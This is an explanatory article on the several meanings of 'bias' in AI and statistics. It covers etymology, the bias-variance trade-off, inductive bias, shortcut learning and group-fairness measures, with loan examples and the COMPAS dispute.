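# The Word "Bias" in AI Research: Technical Meanings and Negative Connotation

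## What "bias" means and why its use in AI is disputed

"Bias" is a technical term in statistics and machine learning, and in everyday English it is a common word for prejudice. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it both ways, sometimes within one paper. Without context, "this model is biased" can therefore describe either a mathematical quirk or a serious injustice.

In AI, a model is a procedure, nearly always a computer program, that turns information about a case into an output. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. It has records of 10,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's income and debts and whether they repaid. These records are the training data. A program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the records closely, and the bank then runs the model on new applicants. Chatbots are trained similarly, on text instead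 of loan records.

For each applicant, the model produces an estimate of the chance of default. An estimate is a figure worked out from limited data for something nobody can observe directly. Prediction error is the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. If it predicts 10 defaults among 100 borrowers and 14 default, its prediction was four too low. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a population. If 8 in every 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for every applicant will be right 92 percent of the time but useless to the bank, so an error rate means little without the base rate.

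If someone says the bank's model is biased, a statistician will probably take it as a claim about averages, not about who got a loan. Suppose the bank repeatedly drew new samples of past loans and estimated the default rate from each one. The estimates would vary, but if they averaged 10 percent when the true rate was 8 percent, the method would have a statistical bias of two percentage points.

To a machine-learning engineer, "bias" has more meanings. It may mean that a model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, or it may refer to the bias term, a constant inside an artificial neuron that shifts the point at which it responds. The word can also describe the data, and *Word of the Week*, a feature on the website Statistics.com, points out that even specialists then use it in incompatible ways. Some call data biased when they fail to represent the population, others when the groups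 in them are of unequal size. If one borrower in ten lives in the countryside, a training set with one rural loan in ten is unbiased by the first definition but biased by the second. If half the loans are rural, the reverse is true. Engineers often raise a small group's share on purpose, because a model predicts better for that group when it has more examples to learn from.

The newspaper reader will take the sentence to mean that the bank's computer treats some people unfairly, perhaps women or the residents of a poor district. *Word of the Week* assigns this sense both to lay people and to anyone worried about the ethics of AI, so it is not limited to people outside the field.

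The same system can be biased under one of these readings and unbiased under another. A model that overstates every applicant's risk by two points has a statistical bias, though it need not single out any group. A model trained to imitate a bank's old loan officers, who used to turn away people from one district, might match their decisions perfectly on average. It would then have no statistical bias relative to those decisions, but it would still repeat the officers' prejudice. Whether a model counts as biased depends largely on the reference standard, meaning whatever one measures the bias against.

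### From slanting lines to statistics

English took the word "bias" from the French *biais*, "oblique", in the early 1500s. The origin of the French word is uncertain. Jeffrey Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, derives it from a Greek adjective for "crosswise", but the Oxford English Dictionary lists its origin as unknown, according to Grammarphobia's *Our slant on 'bias'* (2017). The earliest known English examples refer to slanting things. A French grammar of 1530 mentions the bias of a hose, and a geometry book of 1551 uses "bias line" for the diagonal of a square.

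By 1570 the word was used in the game of bowls, in which players roll a heavy ball, called a bowl, across a lawn and try to stop it as close as possible to a small target ball. The bowl is lopsided, so it curves as it rolls. WEHD's *Bias*, which reproduces an older historical dictionary entry, explains that makers once loaded one side with lead and later shaped the wood unevenly instead. Players used "bias" for the lopsidedness, the curved path, and the push that sends the bowl along that path. These were all ordinary parts of the game, and a player who knew a bowl's bias allowed for it.

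The figurative use followed within a year or so. A tract of 1571 describes Mary, Queen of Scots, as coming to "her own byace", meaning that she followed her natural bent. By 1646 "biased" could mean unduly or unfairly influenced, and in 1768 the jurist William Blackstone wrote that the law does not suppose even the possibility of "biass or favour in a judge". The word's physical sense has continued alongside the figurative one for some centuries. WEHD also quotes the astronomer John Herschel, who wrote in 1830 about bricks with a "leaning or bias in one direction".

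In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, a review of ten years of research on bias in AI, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) use this history to argue that "bias" in its strictest sense carries no sentiment, since it began as a word for a slant. They also write that the word entered English through the game of bowls, but the earliest examples predate its use in bowls by forty years. This error doesn't affect their argument. A larger problem is that a word's oldest sense is weak evidence of what it means today, as with "nice", which once meant "foolish".

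Statisticians were describing errors as "biased" well before Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who gave the theory of estimation much of its modern form. Ghosh and Wilson suggest that the idea of bias as a bad thing in statistics "possibly began" with him. But *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)*, on the MacTutor history of mathematics site hosted at the University of St Andrews, cites "biased" and "unbiased" errors in an 1897 article by A. L. Bowley, published when Fisher was seven. In that article, unbiased errors are those that average out to zero.

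The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "bias" in the statistical sense dates from July 1900 and comes from Pearson (1900), *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*. The paper introduced what statisticians now call the chi-squared test, a way of deciding whether results stray too far from theory for chance to explain. One of Karl Pearson's illustrations used the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon's data from 26,306 throws of twelve dice, which recorded how many dice showed a five or a six on each throw. Fair dice should show one of those faces 33.33 percent of the time, but Pearson's table works out at 33.77 percent. The difference is small, but over more than 300,000 individual dice, chance is very unlikely to explain it. Pearson calculated odds of 62,499 to 1 against deviations of that size arising at random, and asked whether apparently true dice have "a real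 bias" towards the faces with the most points.

In 1911 G. U. Yule's textbook called a sample biased if the method of drawing it would favour one kind of item over another even in the long run. MacTutor's companion page, *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (E)*, credits Fisher with introducing the terms "estimation" and "estimate" in 1922. It finds the phrase "unbiassed estimate" in Fisher's 1925 textbook but adds that the idea is much older. Fisher may have introduced the phrase, but the word "bias" was in statistical use a generation earlier. Yule's book already treated bias as a defect, but the defect was in the sampling procedure and did not imply prejudice.

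The bias term in neural networks seems to have a different origin. *Word of the Week* describes it as a borrowing from electronics, where "bias" means a fixed voltage that sets the level from which a device operates. Both Merriam-Webster's *Bias* and American Heritage Dictionary's *bias* include this electrical sense. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace the first explicit use of the neural-network term to ADALINE, a single-layer network that the engineer Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. Earlier artificial neurons used a threshold for a similar purpose.

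### What current dictionaries record

Current dictionaries give the critical sense of "bias" a prominent place but differ on how much unfairness it includes. The main sense in Britannica Dictionary's *bias* entry is a tendency to believe that some people or ideas are better than others, which "usually results in treating some people unfairly". The word "usually" allows for a bias that treats nobody unfairly, and the entry explains one of its examples, a writer with a liberal or conservative bias, simply as a writer who favours those views. American Heritage Dictionary separates a preference or inclination, "especially one that inhibits impartial judgment", from an unfair act or policy that stems from prejudice.

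Dictionaries differ in where they place the statistical sense of "bias". American Heritage Dictionary lists it as a separate numbered sense, a sampling or testing error that comes from systematically favouring some outcomes. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries groups "biased sample" with the biased jury and the biased witness, under a sense of *biased* whose definition includes "making unfair judgements". The entry explains a biased sample as one that does not give "fair or accurate" results. A learner relying on it could reasonably conclude that a biased sample and a biased juror have the same fault.

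All these dictionaries also include a milder sense of the word. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries describes a school "biased towards music and art", meaning that it takes a particular interest in those subjects, and Britannica Dictionary allows "bias" to mean a strong interest in something or an ability to do it. Merriam-Webster's *Biased Towards, Biased Against* explains that being biased towards dogs means liking them, and that people sometimes say "I am biased" just to mean that they favour something, as in "My daughter is so talented, but I'm biased." The parent is telling the listener to discount the praise a little, not confessing to wrongdoing.

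Lindloff and Siegert have a similar example, in which a loved one admires a new haircut and is told they are "a bit biased". They then set this use aside because, they say, people who talk about bias in AI clearly mean something negative. They offer no survey as evidence, but the grammar provides some support. The mild sense tends to appear with "towards" and something harmless, or when a speaker admits to a fondness, and "This model is biased" has neither feature. The word also has much harsher uses. Aronson, a clinical pharmacologist who works on bias in medical evidence, notes the fairly recent terms "bias crime" and "bias attack" for forms of hate crime.

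### Where the disagreement lies

AI researchers disagree partly over whether the definition of bias should include unfairness. In an early and influential 1996 treatment of bias in computer systems, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum included it. They reserved the word, as Ghosh and Wilson recount, for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others, which rules out harmless bias by definition.

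Ghosh and Wilson want to return to a definition of bias that doesn't include unfairness. They define bias as a leaning, much like having an opinion, and treat harm as a separate effect that it may cause. They consider it unrealistic to remove bias completely because people with opinions produce every data set, which matters for the many papers that promise "debiasing". They concede that the distinction between bias and harm may matter little to the average user, but they think researchers have a stronger duty to observe it. Of the 189 papers they reviewed, 155 gave no working definition of bias.

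Lindloff and Siegert reach a similar separation through a thought experiment. Someone surveys every child in the world, which makes the sample as representative as possible, and uses the data to train a model that designs a single curriculum. The curriculum still holds a physically disabled boy in Africa and a selectively mute girl in Europe to the same standard and pace, and Lindloff and Siegert expect that most people would call the model biased. They think the right word for this problem is "discrimination". Their conclusion, however, divides "social bias" into a good kind and a bad kind and identifies the bad kind with discrimination, which makes discrimination a type of bias again. Even writers who try to keep the everyday meaning of "bias" out evidently find it hard to do so.

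Three questions run together in this dispute, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

**Is blame part of what the word means?** Perhaps "biased" criticizes whatever it describes, as "cruel" does, and statisticians use the same word with a second meaning. Or perhaps the word only describes a tendency in one direction, and listeners infer blame when a judge or an employer has that tendency. Evidence about how people use and understand the word bears on this question, as do philosophical arguments about how descriptions and evaluations combine.

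Whether the mismatch between the two senses of "bias" misleads readers is an empirical question, and the existence of two senses does not prove that it does. Tailors, for example, cut cloth "on the bias" without having to explain the term. Any confusion could run in either direction. A journalist might read a remark about an average as an accusation, or an engineer might treat a complaint about unfair lending as a matter of arithmetic.

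Researchers could keep using "bias" as they do now, define it each time, attach a qualifier such as "statistical", or reserve it for one sense and find other names for the rest. The choice doesn't follow directly from what the word means. A researcher might think "bias" is neutral and still avoid it in a press release, because the public will hear an accusation. Another might think it always carries blame but still use it in a proof about estimators, where readers are unlikely to take offence.

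## Statistical, inductive and other technical biases

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into an estimate, such as dividing the number of defaults by the number of loans. If T is the estimate and θ is the true value, the estimator's statistical bias is E[T] − θ, where E[T], the expected value of T, is its average over endlessly repeated samples. For the bank that overestimated its default rate by two percentage points on average, the bias is 0.02.

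This definition concerns only the long-run average. An estimator that comes out five points too high half the time and five points too low the other half is unbiased, though it is never right. Most people who need an estimate have only one sample, so they also want to know how far off a single estimate is likely to be. Statisticians usually measure this by the mean squared error, the average of (T − θ)². Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out and makes large errors count for more.

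The mean squared error splits neatly in two. Write m for E[T], and break the error of any one estimate into its distance from the average estimate and the average estimate's distance from the truth:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(T − θ)² = (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average each term over repeated samples. The middle term disappears, because m − θ is a fixed number and T − m averages zero. The average of (T − m)² is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample, and (m − θ)² is the square of the bias. So

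mean squared error = bias² + variance

A biased estimator can be more accurate than an unbiased one if a small bias reduces the variance enough.

### When a biased estimate is the better one

Suppose a statistician has five draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and wants to estimate its variance, a measure of spread. The true variance is 1, unknown to the statistician. The usual method is to subtract the average of the five draws from each draw, square the differences and add them up to get a total, S. Most textbooks then divide S by 4 rather than by 5, the number of draws. The draws lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so S averages 4 instead of 5, and dividing it by 4 gives an estimate that averages 1.

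For normal draws, S follows a chi-squared distribution, the same family of curves that Pearson used to test the dice. Here it has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8. Dividing S by some number c divides its mean by c and its variance by c², which is all one needs to compare different recipes:

| Divide S by | Average estimate | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
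| 5 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Dividing by 5 gives a bias of −0.2 but reduces the mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.36. Dividing by 6 reduces the error slightly further, to the lowest value any divisor can give. Even dividing by 10, which on average gives less than half the true variance, has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased estimator.

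In *Biases*, course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, Wong (2022) calls statistical bias "generally bad" because it leaves estimates further from the truth than they could be, and adds that one can usually correct for it. In this example, however, correcting for it by dividing by 4 instead of 5 makes the typical error larger.

Wong's advice is sound in other circumstances. Suppose 100 laboratories each take five draws and then average their results. Averaging divides the variance by 100 but doesn't change the bias. The unbiased estimate now has a mean squared error of 0.50/100 = 0.005, while dividing by 5 gives 0.04 + 0.32/100 = 0.0432, more than eight times as much. The unbiased estimate has the smaller error only when at least five laboratories pool their results. The choice also depends on what the estimate is for. A bank that sets its reserves according to how much its losses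 vary would set aside too little on average if it divided by 5, so it might reasonably accept a larger error to avoid that bias.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's predictions, with one extra term. Wong imagines training a model repeatedly on new data sets and asks how far its predictions fall from the outcomes. The average squared error is the variance of the predictions, plus the squared bias, plus noise, which is the scatter in the outcomes that no model could predict. A straight line fitted to points that follow a logarithmic curve has low variance, since a new batch of points hardly moves it, but it has high bias wherever the curve bends away from it. Engineers mean this kind of bias when they complain that a model is "too simple". A very flexible model has the opposite problem of low bias but high variance, because it fits the chance variation in its sample as well as the curve.

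Wong calls the squared bias "learning bias", and the notes give Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as an example. But the squared bias is an amount of error, while a preference for simple explanations is something that may cause or prevent that error. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an "inductive bias".

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learning system to prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no system can learn without one. In a 1995 journal article, Gordon and desJardins quote his definition, which counts as bias anything that leads a learner to pick one generalization rather than another, apart from how well each fits the examples.

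For example, suppose a bank records three yes/no facts about each borrower: whether they have a steady job, whether they own a home, and whether they have ever missed a payment. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of borrower. Assume that all borrowers of one kind behave alike. A rule for predicting repayment assigns "repays" or "defaults" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose the bank has seen five of the eight kinds. Each one rules out half of the remaining rules, so the number falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. Those eight rules agree on the five kinds the bank has seen and cover every possible combination of outcomes for the other three. For each unseen kind, four rules therefore predict repayment and four predict default. Even after the bank has seen seven kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. A learner that repeats its records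 but makes no assumptions can't predict the outcome for a kind it hasn't seen.

The bank has to add an assumption to get a prediction. Suppose its records show that three kinds of borrower with steady jobs repaid: homeowners with a missed payment, homeowners with a clean record, and tenants with a clean record. Two kinds without steady jobs defaulted: homeowners with a clean record and tenants with a missed payment. A learner that assumes only one fact matters will conclude that it is the job, since neither of the other two facts fits all five cases. Another learner uses a scorecard, with two points for a steady job, one for owning a home and one for a clean record, and predicts repayment at three points or more. This also fits all five cases. Then a tenant applies who has a steady job and once missed a payment. The single-fact learner predicts repayment, while the scorecard gives the tenant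 two points and predicts default, and the bank's records can't settle which is right.

In *How to Shift Bias* (1996), Turney describes such assumptions by two properties, which he takes from earlier work by Utgoff. A bias is strong if it narrows the choice to relatively few rules, and correct if it allows the learner to pick the right one. The single-fact learner has a strong bias because it can choose from only 8 of the 256 rules: six that follow one fact or its opposite, and two that give everyone the same answer. Its bias is correct only if one of those 8 is the right rule for the borrowers.

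Turney also distinguishes a bias that excludes some rules from one that only ranks them. With a ranking bias, enough evidence can lead the learner to a rule it initially disfavoured, and the amount of evidence needed measures the strength of the preference.

The "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show that no single set of assumptions is best for every problem, a possibility Mitchell's argument leaves open. Averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. In the small bank, if the eight surviving rules are equally likely, any set of predictions for the three unseen kinds will get 1.5 right on average, whether it comes from the single-fact learner, the scorecard or a coin toss. A learner that does better than this under some rules must do worse under others.

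The theorems are less discouraging than they sound, because nobody needs a learner that works equally well in every conceivable world, most of which contain no pattern at all. Turney points out that algorithms that adjust their own bias are subject to the same theorems, yet had performed well on a wider range of real problems than algorithms with a fixed bias. The theorems do mean that anyone who calls an inductive bias good has to specify which problems it is good for.

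Many current neural networks, for example, use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero when a neuron's total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged. These networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, and many researchers regard this "simplicity bias" as a key to their success. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested that belief by letting a training procedure search for activation functions suited to particular tasks. For image classification, the search found functions almost identical to ReLU and GeLU, a smoother variant. On several other tasks, it found functions that favour more complex patterns, and these performed better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that the amount of simplicity bias that tends to work best varies even among image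 tasks.

A ReLU network's bias is mostly of the ranking kind. A large network can represent almost any rule. Wong notes that this removes the bias that comes from being unable to express the right answer, but that deep learning has others. Among all the rules that fit the data, the network tends to learn a simple one.

### How inductive and statistical bias can diverge

A learner with more inductive bias does not necessarily have more statistical bias. Turney shows this in an appendix, using a model small enough to work through by hand.

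The learner guesses a target that is either 0 or 1. It has a built-in leaning of strength s towards one answer. With probability s it follows the leaning, and otherwise it follows the training data, which are wrong with a small probability p. The size of the statistical bias is (1 − s)p if the leaning is towards the right answer, and (1 − s)p + s if it is towards the wrong one.

If training data are wrong 1 percent of the time, a learner with no inductive bias has a statistical bias of 0.01, because it copies the errors in its data. A full-strength inductive bias in the right direction lowers the statistical bias to 0, the minimum, while one in the wrong direction raises it to 1, the maximum. The variance is 0 in both of these cases, since the learner gives the same answer every time. A learner with the strongest inductive bias can therefore be the most accurate or the least accurate, depending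 on the direction of that bias.

It is hard to know the right direction beforehand. Turney simulated this too, with populations of 1,000 learners that evolved over 10,000 generations to match 32 such targets. In one set of runs he fixed the strength of the leanings and let evolution find their direction. When the data were wrong 1 percent of the time, a population with weak leanings (s = 0.25) passed a fitness of 0.5 by generation 24 but levelled off at about 0.77. A population with strong leanings (s = 0.75) took 6,443 generations to pass 0.5 but ended up at 0.91. Starting with no leaning and strengthening it gradually worked best, with a final fitness of 0.98. The model is deliberately simple and its targets never change, so the numbers don't carry over to real systems. But they fit Turney's general advice that a strong bias is risky unless one has good reason to think it correct.

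Turney remarked in passing that the word "bias" "has negative connotations in general usage" before listing the benefits of strong bias. He saw no need to replace the word, and it probably did no harm in a paper for specialists.

### The bias term and the decision threshold

The bias term in a neural network is a constant, not an error or an assumption. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds the bias term. Lindloff and Siegert warn readers not to confuse it with the bias in "bias and variance".

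Suppose a neuron gives an applicant's income a weight of 2 and their debts a weight of −3, both measured in tens of thousands of dollars, and a bank approves the loan if the total is above zero. For someone who earns $50,000 and owes $30,000, the total is 2 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 1, so the bank approves. A bias term of −2 lowers the total to −1, so the bank refuses the same applicant. The weights haven't changed, but the weighted sum of income and debts must now exceed 2 instead of zero. Without a bias term, that threshold would be zero whatever the data. Training normally sets the bias term along with the weights to fit the data better.

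Asking whether the −2 is prejudiced makes no sense, but it determined whether this applicant got the loan, as any other value would have. The psychologist Tom Stafford makes a similar point about a different technical sense of the word. His *Good bias* describes signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime studies of radar operators. An operator looking at a blurred screen can miss a real aircraft or report one that isn't there. The theory treats the operator's ability to tell whether an aircraft is there separately from their leaning towards one of these mistakes, and it calls the leaning "bias".

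A fire alarm must have such a setting. Manufacturers accept many false alarms because a missed fire can kill people, while a false alarm is only annoying. Stafford argues that "even a bias of zero is a bias", because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A bank must also choose how to balance lending to people who will default against refusing people who would repay, and it can be asked to explain its choice.

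### Cognitive bias

Psychologists use "cognitive bias" for a systematic departure of human judgment from a standard such as logic or probability theory. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge uncertain matters using mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that lead to predictable errors. For example, people give too much weight to the first number they hear, or neglect base rates. Calling such a judgment an error presupposes that the standard is the right one. Stafford's example is a coin that has come up heads nine times in a row. If the coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next throw is still even, but a person who begins to doubt the coin may be smarter than one who keeps assuming it is fair. In 2009 Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued that shortcuts can be more accurate than methods that use all the information. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff,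 2022) explains this argument in terms of bias and variance. A complex method fits random variation in past data along with the pattern, while a simple rule that ignores most of the data is somewhat biased but has much lower variance. In an uncertain situation with few observations, the lower variance can matter more than the bias. Dividing by 5 involves the same trade-off. Fabi and Hagendorff accept that shortcuts can also lead to poor decisions, and they expect little benefit from copying them in machines that have ample computing power and face a stable, well-defined problem.

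### Does "necessary" mean "harmless"?

LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* states that this sort of bias "is not a bad thing", because without it nobody could draw any conclusion from data, not even that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is correct about having some inductive bias, but a particular model's inductive bias may still be a reason to worry.

The small bank example shows where the reasoning fails. Both learners had and needed an inductive bias, but only the scorecard rejected the tenant with a steady job and a missed payment. If the tenant would have repaid, the rejection was a mistake that Mitchell's argument does not justify, because the single-fact learner also met his requirement and would have approved the loan. Mitchell showed that a learner needs some assumption, but whether to use a particular one depends on its effects.

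*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment on the bias toward simple cues, in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one picture. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks did the same, as did networks trained with several standard methods for improving robustness. This does no harm as long as digits and photographs keep matching, but it becomes a problem when the simple cue is only usually right.

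Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, created that situation. In one of their tests, a standard image network had to sort pictures by whether a small red square was dark or bright. They arranged the 800 training pictures so that the brightness of the background indicated the same answer in 98 percent of them, leaving 16 exceptions, 8 in each of two minority groups. The square indicated the right answer every time, so a learner that looked for the most reliable sign would have chosen it.

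The network classified pictures by their background. It got all 800 training pictures right, but it had evidently memorized the 16 exceptions without learning anything general from them. On 1,600 new pictures, divided equally among the four combinations of square and background, its accuracy for the worst group was 1.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its overall accuracy was 51 percent, because it was almost always right about the majority groups and almost always wrong about the minorities. This is Mitchell's problem in a large network. Classifying by the square and classifying by the background while memorizing 16 exceptions both fit the training data perfectly, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned.

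Delzer and Bender think the simplicity of the misleading cue mattered. Accuracy for the worst group was 7.3 percent when the task was to recognize a smile and the cue was a watermark, but 38.2 percent when the task was to recognize blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, which a network must piece together from many features of a face. When the cue was misleading for only one of the two classes, the figures were 1.0 percent for smiles and 40.6 percent for hair.

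This comparison is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the tasks differ in more than the cue and each version had only one network. Another test, on breast cancer tissue images from two hospitals, fits the pattern less well. The misleading cue was the image's tint, which seems about as simple as a watermark, yet accuracy for the worst group was 9.2 percent in one version and 42.1 percent in the other.

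The experiment does show that the outcome wasn't inevitable. One of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender tried alters training pictures until the network changes its answer, then uses a more reliable judge to decide whether the answer should have changed. In their tests, the judge was a second network trained on balanced data. Retraining the first network's final layer with the corrected pictures raised its accuracy for the worst group in the red-square test from 1.8 to 88.3 percent. The corrected network still has an inductive bias, as it must, but one better suited to this task. Because the original data fitted both rules, the correction required outside information, as one would expect from Mitchell's argument.

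The reason a simple cue can win is partly a matter of timing. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied a collection of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Their network picked up the background much sooner than the bird. For a simplified mathematical model of a network, they proved that this happens early in training whenever

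βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ is the strength of the misleading cue, β꜀ is the strength of the genuine one, and α is the share of training examples in which the two cues agree. If they agree in 95 percent of examples, 2α − 1 is 0.9, and the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If they agree in 60 percent, the background needs to be five times as strong.

After ordinary training, the network classified about 98 percent of the birds correctly on average, but only 81 percent in the worst group. Training on a carefully chosen tenth of the pictures raised accuracy in the worst group to 92 percent but lowered the average to 93 percent, so the original bias is preferable if only average accuracy matters.

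Similar delays in learning occur with data about people, where a mistake can wrong someone. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained a network on census records to predict who had a high income. High-income women made up 3 percent of the training data. After the network reached 90 percent accuracy overall, it needed 416 percent more training to reach 90 percent for these women. The main cause is the group's small size, not the simplicity of a pattern. Because the group is defined by income as well as sex, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of being a woman. Still, a bank that stopped training once overall accuracy looked good could end up with a large disparity in accuracy between groups.

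Statistical bias introduced on purpose can also affect how a model's errors differ between groups. Ridge regression shrinks a model's coefficients towards zero, which adds some statistical bias but lowers variance. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the amount of shrinkage affects different groups. It finds that there may be a best setting for avoiding amplified disparities, and that some differences in error between groups persist however large the model becomes. The setting that gives a bank its lowest average error need not be the one that makes errors most equal across groups of borrowers.

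## Differences between groups: when they are wrong and when they are wanted

If a bank discovers that its model makes more mistakes about one group of borrowers than another, somebody will probably call the model biased. They may mean that a group disparity exists, that it has a particular cause, or that it is wrong. Anyone with the records can check the disparity by counting. Finding the cause is harder because it requires investigating how the bank collected its data and why some borrowers default. Whether the disparity is wrong is a moral or legal question, and people who agree on the numbers and causes can still disagree about it.

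### One model, several measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. If the bank lent to all of them, 50 in A and 20 in B would default. The bank's model flags the applicants it rates as risky, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
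| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable payers flagged | 20% | 5% |

The bank's flags are equally reliable in both groups and catch the same share of defaulters, but customers in A who repay can correctly complain that they are four times as likely to be flagged as customers in B who repay.

Researchers have names for these standards. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines "predictive parity" as flags being right equally often in each group, which this model achieves. "Error rate balance" requires equal false negative rates (the share of defaulters the model misses) and equal false positive rates (the share of reliable payers it flags). The model meets only the first requirement. It also fails "statistical parity", which requires it to flag the same share of each group, because it flags half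 of A and a fifth of B. A model is "calibrated" if any given score goes with the same risk in both groups. This one isn't, because 20 percent of the unflagged applicants in A would default, compared with 5 percent in B.

A better programmer could not remove the conflict while the groups default at different rates. Write p for the share of a group that would default, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, and FNR for the false negative rate. Chouldechova shows that the false positive rate, FPR, is then fixed:

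FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When 80 percent of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Group A therefore has 10 wrong flags alongside its 40 correct ones. Those 10 are among 50 reliable payers, so the false positive rate is 20 percent. Group B has 4 wrong flags alongside its 16 correct ones, among 80 reliable payers, so its rate is 5 percent. In the formula, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 for both groups, and the rates differ only because p/(1 − p), the ratio of defaulters to reliable payers, is 1 in A and 0.25 in B.

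The bank can equalize the false positive rates only by giving something else up. It could reduce A's rate to 5 percent and keep its flags 80 percent right, but it would then catch only 20 percent of A's defaulters instead of 80. Or it could flag 12 more reliable payers in B, which would raise B's rate to 20 percent, but flags in B would then be right only half the time, and nobody in A would be better off. A more accurate model would help. If flags were right 95 percent of the time, the rates would fall to about 4 percent in A and 1 percent in B, but A's rate would still be four times B's. The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the model never flags a reliable payer.

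A model will nearly always fail some standard of equal treatment, so "the model treats groups unequally" is not much of an accusation by itself. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) recommends that anyone who calls a system biased specify which standard it breaks, and whether breaking it is undesirable in that context and why.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes how journalists tested the program in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists compared people's scores with their arrests over the next two years, and counted any score above 4 as a prediction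 of higher risk.

COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45 percent, as higher risk. For white defendants who did not reoffend, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23 percent. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, with 48 percent of white reoffenders rated as low risk, compared with 28 percent of black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

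Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's tables, among defendants with higher scores, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met both standards, and that its error rates did differ between the groups. Overall, 51 percent of black defendants in these data reoffended, compared with 39 percent of white defendants, so any score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

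The equation requires a gap but doesn't set its size. If COMPAS had matched its overall precision (61 percent) in both groups and caught its overall share of reoffenders (63 percent) in each, the false positive rates would have been about 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, at 45 percent to 23 percent, because COMPAS caught 72 percent of black reoffenders but only 52 percent of white ones. Mathematical inevitability is therefore a poor defence of the gap's actual size, though it is a good answer to anyone who expects no gap at all.

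Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, write that several papers "refuted" ProPublica's claim of bias. "Refuted" is too strong if it refers to these replies, which showed that COMPAS met other standards but did not show that its error rates were equal. ProPublica did make a mistake in assembling its data, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent. The correction also changes the share of high scores that proved right, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

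### Causes and uses

COMPAS's critics and defenders both measured reoffending by new arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects the conduct of the police. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) calls this problem "label bias", meaning that the outcome the model learns to predict is a distorted record of what people did. It also describes "selective labels". A bank, for instance, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

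The difference may also be real but have an unjust cause. For example, more people in group A may default because banks have long charged them higher interest. The flags are calculated the same way whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. Better record-keeping would correct a distorted label but wouldn't help people whose loans really are harder to repay.

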